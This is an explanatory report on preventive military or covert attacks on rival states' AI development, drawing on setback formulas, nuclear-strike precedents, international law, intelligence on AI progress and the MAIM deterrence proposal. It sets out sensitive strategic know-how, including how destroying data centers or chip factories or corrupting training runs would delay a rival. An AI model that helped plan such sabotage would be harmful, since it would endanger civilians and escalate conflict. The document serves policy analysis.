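A simple formula gives the setback from an attack on data centers:

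S = T × log₂(1/(1 − f))

An attack sets a country back by the time its remaining compute takes to grow to the old level. If the attack destroys half of the country's compute, the rest has to double once. If it destroys three quarters, the rest has to double twice, and if it destroys nine tenths, 3.3 times. Epoch AI measured a doubling time of nine months, so these setbacks would be nine, 18 and 30 months. Destroying the Colossus 2 data center alone would set the United States back by about two weeks.

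The formula assumes that a country with half as much compute can add only half as much from then on. But if the attack spares the chip factories, deliveries can continue on schedule. The country would then return to its old level in T × log₂(1 + f), where T is again the doubling time and f is the share destroyed. If its compute had been on track to double in nine months, it would recover within nine months even after losing everything. It would still be behind its original schedule at that point, but the new chips would soon outnumber the lost ones.

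| Share destroyed | Setback by the first formula | Time to regain the old level if deliveries continue | Remaining lag behind schedule after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 5.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 75% | 18 months | 7.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 8.3 months | 3.3 months |

The larger setbacks would last only if the attacker kept destroying the same share of all new compute, which would mean a long war. The estimates of smaller setbacks assume that the victim can still buy, house and power its chips. Investors and insurers might refuse to back buildings that an enemy had just shown it could destroy, in which case the government would have to pay for them.

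An attack might slow AI research by a smaller proportion than it reduced the country's compute. If copies of the best models' weights survived, researchers could keep using those models on the remaining chips. The government could also give its most important project priority. A project that used a tenth of the country's compute before the attack could continue at full size after nine tenths was destroyed, if it received all the remaining chips and they were suitable. That would leave no domestic compute for everyone else who depended on AI.

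Cloud capacity rented abroad would help China too. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of the compute inside China, the country would still have about 30 percent of its total, mostly the 1 million H100-equivalents it uses abroad. The first formula would then give a setback of 16 months instead of 30, unless the United States cut off the rentals. With little access to American chips, China's compute would take longer to double. If each doubling took 18 months, every setback in the table would be twice as long.

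Even a short delay could look valuable to a government that believed its rival was months away from superintelligence. The nine-month setback from losing half of all American compute is longer than America's seven-month lead over China, but most of the effect would soon fade if chip deliveries continued. China would also have to expect retaliation against its own data centers, of which it has fewer. Attacks on nuclear programs raise the same question of whether a delay is worth the consequences for the attacker.

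A country might neglect its defenses because building them can delay new compute. By the first formula, if putting new data centers underground delayed all new compute by six months, the country would fall as far behind schedule as if an attack had destroyed 37 percent of its compute. A government that thought such an attack unlikely and the race close would be tempted to keep building above ground.

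### Taiwan's chip factories

Destroying TSMC's factories in Taiwan would have no immediate effect on AI research, because existing chips would keep working, but the damage would grow over time. If compute would otherwise have doubled every nine months, a country that received no new chips would have half as much as planned after nine months, a quarter after 18 and an eighth after 27. The setback would last as long as the factories were out of action, which could be years, and the country could not avoid it by buying chips elsewhere.

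An attacker that struck only chip factories would have to choose between acting early and acting on good evidence. Such an attack would do the most harm several years before a rival completes a superintelligence, but at that stage no government can be sure that the rival will succeed. If the attacker waits until the danger is obvious, the rival may already have all the chips it needs. Attacking both factories and data centers would work at either time, because it would destroy the existing chips and the means of replacing them. But it would also mean a much larger war, centered on Taiwan.

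China also depends on Taiwanese chips, so it might prefer to capture the industry or blockade the island. The Modern War Institute notes that Taiwan is building AI data centers in the south, away from Taipei, and that seizing them intact could become a goal of an invasion. Captured chip factories might be of little use, because they need foreign machines, materials and engineers, which the United States and its allies would try to withhold.

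TSMC's new factories in the United States would keep some chips coming if Taiwan's production stopped. An attacker would therefore have to strike the United States itself to cut off America's supply completely.

### Data centers and the law of armed conflict

The main legal test comes from Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It allows attacks only on military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. China has joined the protocol. The United States and Iran have signed but not ratified it, though most lawyers regard these rules as binding on every state as customary law.

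A data center that serves both an army and the public can therefore be a lawful target, but a particular attack on it may still be unlawful. The attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. It must also not attack if it expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law is less settled on how far the attacker must count indirect harm, such as the deaths of patients because a hospital loses its records. Experts also disagree about whether civilian data is an "object" that the law protects.

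Iran's explanation addresses the first part of the test. If the Bahrain site really supported American military operations, it may have been a military objective, but Iran would still have had to weigh the harm to banks and other civilian users. The declaration against 18 companies is much harder to defend, because whether a building is a lawful target depends on what it contributes to the war, not on who owns it. Backups weaken both the military and the legal case for an attack, because destroying a building may bring no definite advantage if the army's programs can move to another region within minutes.

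The United States defines lawful targets more broadly than most countries do, counting objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, which can include parts of its economy. Under this definition, more commercial data centers, including America's own, would be lawful targets.

An attacker could argue that a data center training a superintelligence in peacetime had a military purpose, since the legal test for a military objective covers intended future use, but it would have to show more than a suspicion about what the finished system might do. The attacker would also need a legal ground for using force at all, and the United Nations Charter permits force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. Some states accept self-defense against an imminent attack, but few lawyers accept it against a danger that may be years away. A preventive strike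 on a rival's AI would therefore probably be illegal even if every building it hit was a military objective.

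## What did attacks on nuclear programs achieve?

Attacks on nuclear programs are the closest precedent for a preventive attack on a rival's AI, because the attackers wanted to stop a weapon that did not yet exist. Most of the attacks delayed the program, and the available estimates of the delay range from a few months to two years. But nearly all the targets were weak states without nuclear weapons.

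### When states attack

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries that had no nuclear weapons. The first was a failed British commando raid in 1942 on a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, which it needed for its reactor designs. Allied bombers set production back by a few months in 1943, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. In at least seven other pairs of countries, one government seriously considered attacking the other's program but did not.

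Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied what predicted whether a state would attack, or consider attacking, another state's nuclear program between 1941 and 2000. They found that a state was more likely to do so if it had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly authoritarian, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Many of their measures of an attack's downsides and chance of success had no significant effect.

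These results suggest that fear of a particular rival matters more than how easy its program is to destroy. The United States and China fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and China is authoritarian, so the findings would suggest that an American attack on Chinese AI is more likely than a Chinese attack on American AI. But the data are limited, and they provide little evidence about risks as severe as nuclear retaliation, because so few of the targets could have retaliated that way.

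### China, 1963–64

The case most like an American attack on Chinese AI is the attack on China's nuclear program that the United States considered but decided against. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that President John F. Kennedy expected China's first nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. The head of the US arms control agency remembered Kennedy musing about sending an unmarked plane to destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them. Officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and discussed a commando raid with Taiwan's government. They also asked the Soviet Union to join in, but its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused.

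By late 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department official, had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia, and that attacking without Soviet help would damage the United States politically. Even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove America's basic advantage, according to the State Department study quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). President Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy, also wanted to avoid a confrontation during the 1964 election campaign. China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964, less than three weeks before the vote.

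The State Department study predicted, in the bargaining model's terms, a small shift in power. That forecast held up well for decades. The United States kept its alliances in Asia and never fought a nuclear-armed China.

American intelligence on China's program was poor throughout. Burr and Richelson report that analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. A strike on only the suspected plutonium facilities might not have delayed the first test.

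American threats had also given China a reason to want the bomb. Mao Zedong authorized the program in January 1955, during a crisis with the United States over islands held by Taiwan. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute, the U.S. government understood that China wanted nuclear weapons at least partly for its own security.

### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, even though the reactor was subject to inspection by the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

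Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and instead secretly set out to enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope that bombs require. The political scientist Dan Reiter cited figures in 2005 showing that the program grew from 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000, and its budget from $400 million to $10 billion. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the Iraqi program, argued in 2011 that Iraq had no real weapons program before the raid and started one because of it. Some of the growth might have happened without the raid, since Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran.

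The new program was also harder to find. When the United States went to war with Iraq in 1991, its planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than 20, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official American study.

Defenders of the raid on the Osirak reactor can reply that ten years of enrichment work did not give Iraq a bomb, while the reactor might have given it one sooner. Nobody can measure the delay, because nobody knows what Iraq would have done with the reactor.

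### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is better evidence about covert sabotage. Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, which spin the material at very high speed. The worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while the operators saw normal readings. In 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's nearly 9,000 centrifuges.

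The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated Stuxnet had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Skeptics thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers could fix.

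Experts could not agree on whether the sabotage at Natanz had delayed Iran by two years or hardly at all, even though inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges and weighed the uranium. The effects of a similar attack on AI would be harder to measure, because an attacker who corrupted a company's training runs would have no inspectors' reports to consult.

### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar in Syria that North Korea had helped build and that was not yet operating. Fuhrmann recounts that President George W. Bush had refused Israel's request that the United States bomb it because he expected "severe blowback". There was very little blowback, and Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the ruins to keep inspectors from learning more and is not thought to have built another reactor.

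Secrecy probably helped, because Syria denied that the building was a reactor and Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018, so President Bashar al-Assad had no public humiliation to avenge. Syria had also depended on foreign help and had put most of its effort into a single building. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made a second attempt to build a reactor very difficult.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

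Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025. They attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, starting a war that was still unsettled in late November. Both times they said they wanted to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Iran says its program is peaceful.

Before the first attack, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months if it decided to. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. By these estimates, the attack added three to nine months. In July 2025 the Pentagon publicly claimed a delay of one to two years.

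Two months into the 2026 war, the intelligence estimate had not changed. The Americans were mostly attacking conventional forces, and few important nuclear targets remained that they could safely destroy. The estimate may not fully reflect Israel's killing of leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks the loss of their practical know-how has made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Attacks on nuclear scientists have a long history. Georgia Tech researchers found that at least four countries had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programs.

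The damage to the buildings has lasted. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair them, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is a short technical step from the 90 percent that weapons typically use and would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. According to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), the IAEA is supposed to check such material every month, but it has not been able to since June 2025.

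The first attack also disrupted an inspection from which the attackers might have learned more. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). That month, Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not return to the sites until the war had ended permanently.

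Iran is also building underground. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has named Pickaxe Mountain as the first target if bombing resumes, though he says the United States has seen no real activity there. Pickaxe Mountain is a tunnel complex near Natanz that the June 2025 strikes did not hit. The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026) describes another mountain site, where work began in December 2025. Albright's institute does not know the site's purpose but cannot rule out a nuclear one.

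The second war has done the attackers much more harm than the raids on Iraq and Syria did. By late November, 23 American service members had died, and Iran had choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, blocking about a fifth of the world's oil supply. In May, Iranian drones struck a working nuclear power plant in the UAE, according to the United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*. Force has not made Iran more willing to compromise either. In July, US analysts judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

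### Who got the bomb?

On a simple count, attacking looks remarkably effective. The table leaves out countries that already had nuclear weapons when a rival considered attacking them.

| Target | Attackers, or states that considered attacking | What happened to the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacked** | | |
| Germany | Britain, the United States and Norwegian saboteurs, 1942–44 | No bomb before its defeat |
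| Iraq | Iran, Israel, the United States and Britain, 1980–98 | No bomb; inspectors dismantled the program after 1991 |
| Syria | Israel, 2007 | No bomb |
| Iran | Iraq in the 1980s; Israel and the United States later | No known bomb as of December 2026 |
| **Considered, but not attacked** | | |
| China | United States, 1960s | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | Egypt, 1967 | Built its first bombs at about that time |
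| South Africa | Soviet Union, 1970s | Built six bombs, then gave them up |
| Pakistan | India, 1980s | Tested in 1998 |
| India | Pakistan, 1984 | Had tested a device in 1974; tested weapons in 1998 |
| North Korea | South Korea, 1991; United States, 1994 | Tested in 2006 |

None of the four countries that were attacked is known to have built a bomb, and all six of the others did. But the attacks explain only part of this. Germany and Iraq lost wars, and inspectors with the right to search Iraq finished eliminating its program. Attackers also picked easier targets, and countries strong enough to deter an attack were often also strong enough to finish a bomb. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel struck, and neither was about to complete a weapon. Fuhrmann writes that India held back from bombing Pakistan partly because it expected the world to condemn it. The United States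 feared the military consequences of attacking North Korea.

Of the 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007, those in peacetime caused fairly small delays. Wartime attacks achieved less, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The most effective attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attacker's legal case is weakest.

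An attack can delay a program and make the government behind it more determined. After Iraq lost a reactor, it pursued a much larger program in secret. Iran lost its main enrichment plants, but outsiders can no longer account for its uranium. Syria's program is the only one that a single attack seems to have ended, and Syria had little ability to start again.

It is also unclear how much danger the attackers prevented. Fuhrmann cites a study of more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001, which found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at forcing adversaries to give in. Leaders may similarly overestimate what a rival could do with advanced AI. But if superintelligence could disarm other states, as some strategists expect, it would give its owner much more power than a nuclear weapon does, and the reasons to attack would be stronger than the nuclear record suggests.

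### How AI differs as a target

A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a country that loses its stock has to make more in large, specialized plants. The IAEA had been measuring Iran's uranium for years and has still lost track of it. An attacker trying to eliminate every copy of a rival's AI model would have a far harder search, because a developer can copy the model's weights in minutes and there would be no inspectors' records to start from.

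Iran's uranium stockpile will be as useful for weapons in ten years as it is now, while a hidden AI model is likely to be out of date within a year. A country that saves its models but loses its data centers still has to replace the computers to keep competing. AI programs therefore resemble nuclear programs most closely in their supply chains, because TSMC's chip factories are as much of a bottleneck for AI as the Norwegian heavy-water plant was for Germany's nuclear program.

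Nuclear programs also have clearer milestones than AI development. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5, 60 or 90 percent, and other countries can detect a nuclear test from its seismic waves. AI improves gradually, and there is no agreed level at which it becomes intolerable, so a state that waited for better evidence before attacking might not recognize its last chance to act.

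Most advanced AI belongs to private companies, whereas governments ran most of the nuclear programs that were attacked. Neither private ownership nor foreign partners guarantee safety from attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that French companies had supplied, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's Bushehr power plant, which a West German company had begun building. The German company did not return, and the plant began supplying electricity only in 2011, after Russia took over the project. If an attack scared investors away from AI, the targeted country's government could respond as Iraq did after Israel's strike, by moving the work into a secret state program with more money. An attack would probably also harm some of the attacker's own people, because AI companies have customers and investors in many countries.

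The biggest difference is that the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. No nuclear power has bombed another's nuclear program. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's facilities during a border crisis in 1969, five years after the first Chinese test, but didn't. Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, fired missiles toward Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in 1991, but they missed. Kennedy could consider destroying the Chinese program with a single plane because China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas it now has hundreds.

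## What do rival states know and believe about each other's AI progress?

When Israel decided to bomb Iraq's nuclear program, it had a reactor as evidence. A government considering an attack on a rival's AI program would have weaker evidence that the rival was close to a dangerous capability and that an attack could still stop it. Its leaders' beliefs would matter as much as the facts, since Burdette and Demelash expect an attack only if leaders foresee a sudden and lasting shift in power.

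### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see most of what goes into AI. Satellites photograph data centers, customs records show chip sales, and companies tell their shareholders what they spend. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

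These figures measure how much AI work a country could do, but not what it is doing. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. One H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three days, and the much smaller data center at Horinger could do so in about five weeks. A fairly modest site could therefore train a leading model if its owner knew the right methods, although finding those methods also takes a lot of computing.

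Anyone can also test the models that companies release, but the results are imprecise. The institute METR rates models by how long the hardest tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. According to Understanding AI, METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a range of five to 66 hours. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures but not on the fourth, and could not establish a precise growth rate.

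It is hard for a state to observe a rival's unreleased models, its new algorithms, or how much of its research is done by AI. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month gap between China and the United States doesn't cover unreleased models, because outsiders can only compare models they can use.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic showed how hard AI progress is to judge even from inside a company. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. The company gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of computing and algorithmic progress, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length.

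METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, so an intelligence service that had only counted Anthropic's chips would have missed it.

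Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI but considered this number very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these estimates little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because one person's productivity is not the whole company's. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey to assess the risk from automated research.

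The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train models to reason. Anthropic's pace may have doubled a year later for the same reason. The difference between the explanations would matter to a rival government because a better training method might raise the pace once, whereas automated research could keep raising it.

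METR presumably had better evidence on this question than it could publish. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

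METR reports that its team still disagreed after reviewing all the evidence, including the redacted material, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to fit it together. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that AI companies normally keep secret. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its "loss", or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave the losses of the company's models on OpenAI's own computer code. The losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for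 a model that began producing major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the mathematical model.

Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate, or in about three or four years at the old one.

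So a foreign analyst would need to know whether the new rate will last. Pachocki credits it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) argues that two years of delayed improvements probably arrived at once, in which case the pace should slow again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

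Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. The table gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, as reported by IT之家. The capability index combines many tests, and higher is better.

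| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An analyst who had stolen only the losses would have thought GPT-4.5 was the most advanced of the four models and seen almost no difference among the others. Comparing losses across companies is even harder because they use different test data. Microsoft's AI chief says the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

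OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. A reader could be alarmed that the rate doubled in seven months, or reassured that the agents still failed more than half the time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker abilities than popular forecasts imply.

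### What a foreign intelligence service could infer

China's intelligence services could learn from these disclosures that the leading American companies have sped up, that they have better models than the ones they sell, and roughly when they trained some of those models. METR's public report listed three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Within days, dprkay (2026) had used the report's graph to guess which product line one of the three models belonged to, in *dprkay's Shortform*. News of Kaplan's figures appeared in Chinese the day after Anthropic published them.

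Estimating how long an attacker had left would be much harder. Suppose Chinese analysts believed that Anthropic was two years from a dangerous capability at its old pace. The capability would arrive in about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at twice the pace, and eight months at three times the pace. METR considers all three speeds plausible, and the two-year figure would itself be a guess. An attack that took ten months to prepare would come in time at the two slower speeds but too late at the fastest.

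Espionage would help less than one might expect. Chinese hackers might well obtain the evidence that Anthropic redacted, given the state of the companies' security. But METR's staff had that evidence and help from the people who produced it, and still arrived at a range of 1.3 to three. A spy also couldn't steal a description of the danger, since Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what the capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 will be. That is a problem for any deterrence scheme that needs a clear trigger for sabotage.

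American analysts can study the weights and technical reports that many Chinese companies publish. A secret project would publish neither, and Horinger's capacity suggests that such a project would not need an enormous building.

### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

In a collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about a rival's AI progress is more dangerous than AGI itself. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. If a state cannot tell what its rival is building, it assumes the worst and may decide to strike before it falls further behind. Kreps points to the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

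Kreps expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, and thinks a quicker and more open transition would leave less time for such mistakes. Governments could disclose test results and how much computing and energy they used without revealing their algorithms. Once AGI existed, it could also help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a military exercise. Kreps concedes that a state that opened up alone might be at a disadvantage, and that leaders might trust a mistaken forecast.

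Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is the danger. Companies in a close race take less care over safety. They used to hold back some models for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, which would leave governments little time to adapt. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

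The collection's editors think the answer depends partly on whether competition makes companies less open. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI published its losses even though this helped its competitors, and Anthropic responded by publishing its own. But Anthropic withheld the explanation for its speed-up, partly because sharing it could make others faster. Companies seem able to publish results while racing, though publishing their methods may accelerate the race.

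Kreps's remedy also addresses only one of the two causes of war in Fearon's theory. Better information would prevent an attack based on a false alarm, but not one caused by a commitment problem. If China knew for certain that an American company was six months from a decisive capability, it might be more inclined to attack than if it were unsure.

Openness can also help companies slow down. Pachocki and Kaplan both want companies to share measurements so that they can do so at agreed points. Brundage likewise calls for safety standards that outsiders can verify. Governments could build on such measurements in a verification agreement.

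### What Beijing appears to believe

China's leaders do not seem to be organizing their AI policy around AGI. Chan testified in April 2026 that they want to use AI throughout the economy, from factories to hospitals, and are competing to make models cheaper, get more people using them, and put AI into robots and other machines. Some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about achieving AGI.

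CNAS considered four interpretations of China's pursuit of AGI and found that a messy, still-developing mix of all four described it best. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

Official documents mostly fit this picture. China's 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Progress toward such goals is gradual, and a country that misses one can still catch up. But in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously. The phrase can mean either AGI or AI with general uses.

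China's spending is also hard to interpret. Chan compares China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would want its own chips, but so would one that had lost access to American chips and needed chips for its factories. Chan also suggests that China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly reflects its shortage of computing power. Beijing might prioritize AGI more if that shortage eased.

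### What Washington appears to believe

The US government talks more openly about a race, but its documents do not define what winning would mean either. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to be able to use the latest commercial models within 30 days of their release. He wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. This plan to stay ahead through constant upgrades would make less sense if officials expected one breakthrough to decide the race.

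President Trump disagreed with the AI companies' call for a slowdown in September 2026, The Indian Express reports. We can infer little from this about what he expects from AGI, because he could oppose a slowdown either because he thinks AGI is hype or because he thinks it will decide the contest with China and fears losing. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS, which suggests they saw at least some shared risks.

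Other Americans in official positions have come closer to treating AGI as a decisive prize. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The recommendation was not binding, but a Chinese analyst could reasonably take it as a sign of where American policy might go.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly identified a single threshold that it expects to decide the rivalry. Their private beliefs may differ, particularly if either has considered an attack. Beijing may judge American intentions partly by what American companies say, and OpenAI's plan to build an AI researcher by March 2028 sounds much more like a race to a threshold than anything in the Pentagon's strategy. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a distinct event nor visible to others. Officials who believed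 in a threshold could then spend months arguing over whether their rival had crossed it.

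## Could the threat of mutual sabotage keep the peace?

If rivals could reliably sabotage each other's attempts to build superintelligence, each might decide that trying was pointless and negotiate instead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hoped for this outcome when they proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Critics doubt that states could carry out the threat, and fear that it could start the war it is meant to prevent.

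### The prediction and the proposal

MAIM is both a prediction and a proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to sabotage any rival that seems about to build superintelligence, because the state would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. They propose that states turn this threat into a system of deterrence, with known limits and warnings, so that the threat alone is usually enough. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, criticize the original paper for not clearly separating the prediction from the proposal.

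The prediction could come true even if the proposal failed. States might sabotage each other constantly without slowing down much or feeling safer. So evidence that governments have a motive for sabotage is not evidence that threatening it would keep the peace.

Under the proposal, great powers would keep developing AI and competing over it, but only a bid for dominance would justify an attack. The leading example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own.

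### The escalation ladder and its conditions

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses to a dangerous project as a ladder with five rungs.

| Rung | What the threatened state does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what its rival is building and where |
| Covert sabotage | Uses hackers or insiders to spoil the work secretly |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts data centers or their power supply |
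| Kinetic attack | Physically destroys AI facilities |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI |

Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival several chances to back down. It also suits an attacker that does not know which measures will work, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Sabotage makes a rival's AI project likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Threatening to attack targets unrelated to AI is deterrence by punishment, because it would leave the rival worse off even if the project succeeded. MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial less likely to escalate, but it may not deter anyone unless failure is almost certain.

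For the system to be stable, states would have to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them. Inspections would help them distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI, and they might eventually set up joint off-switches.

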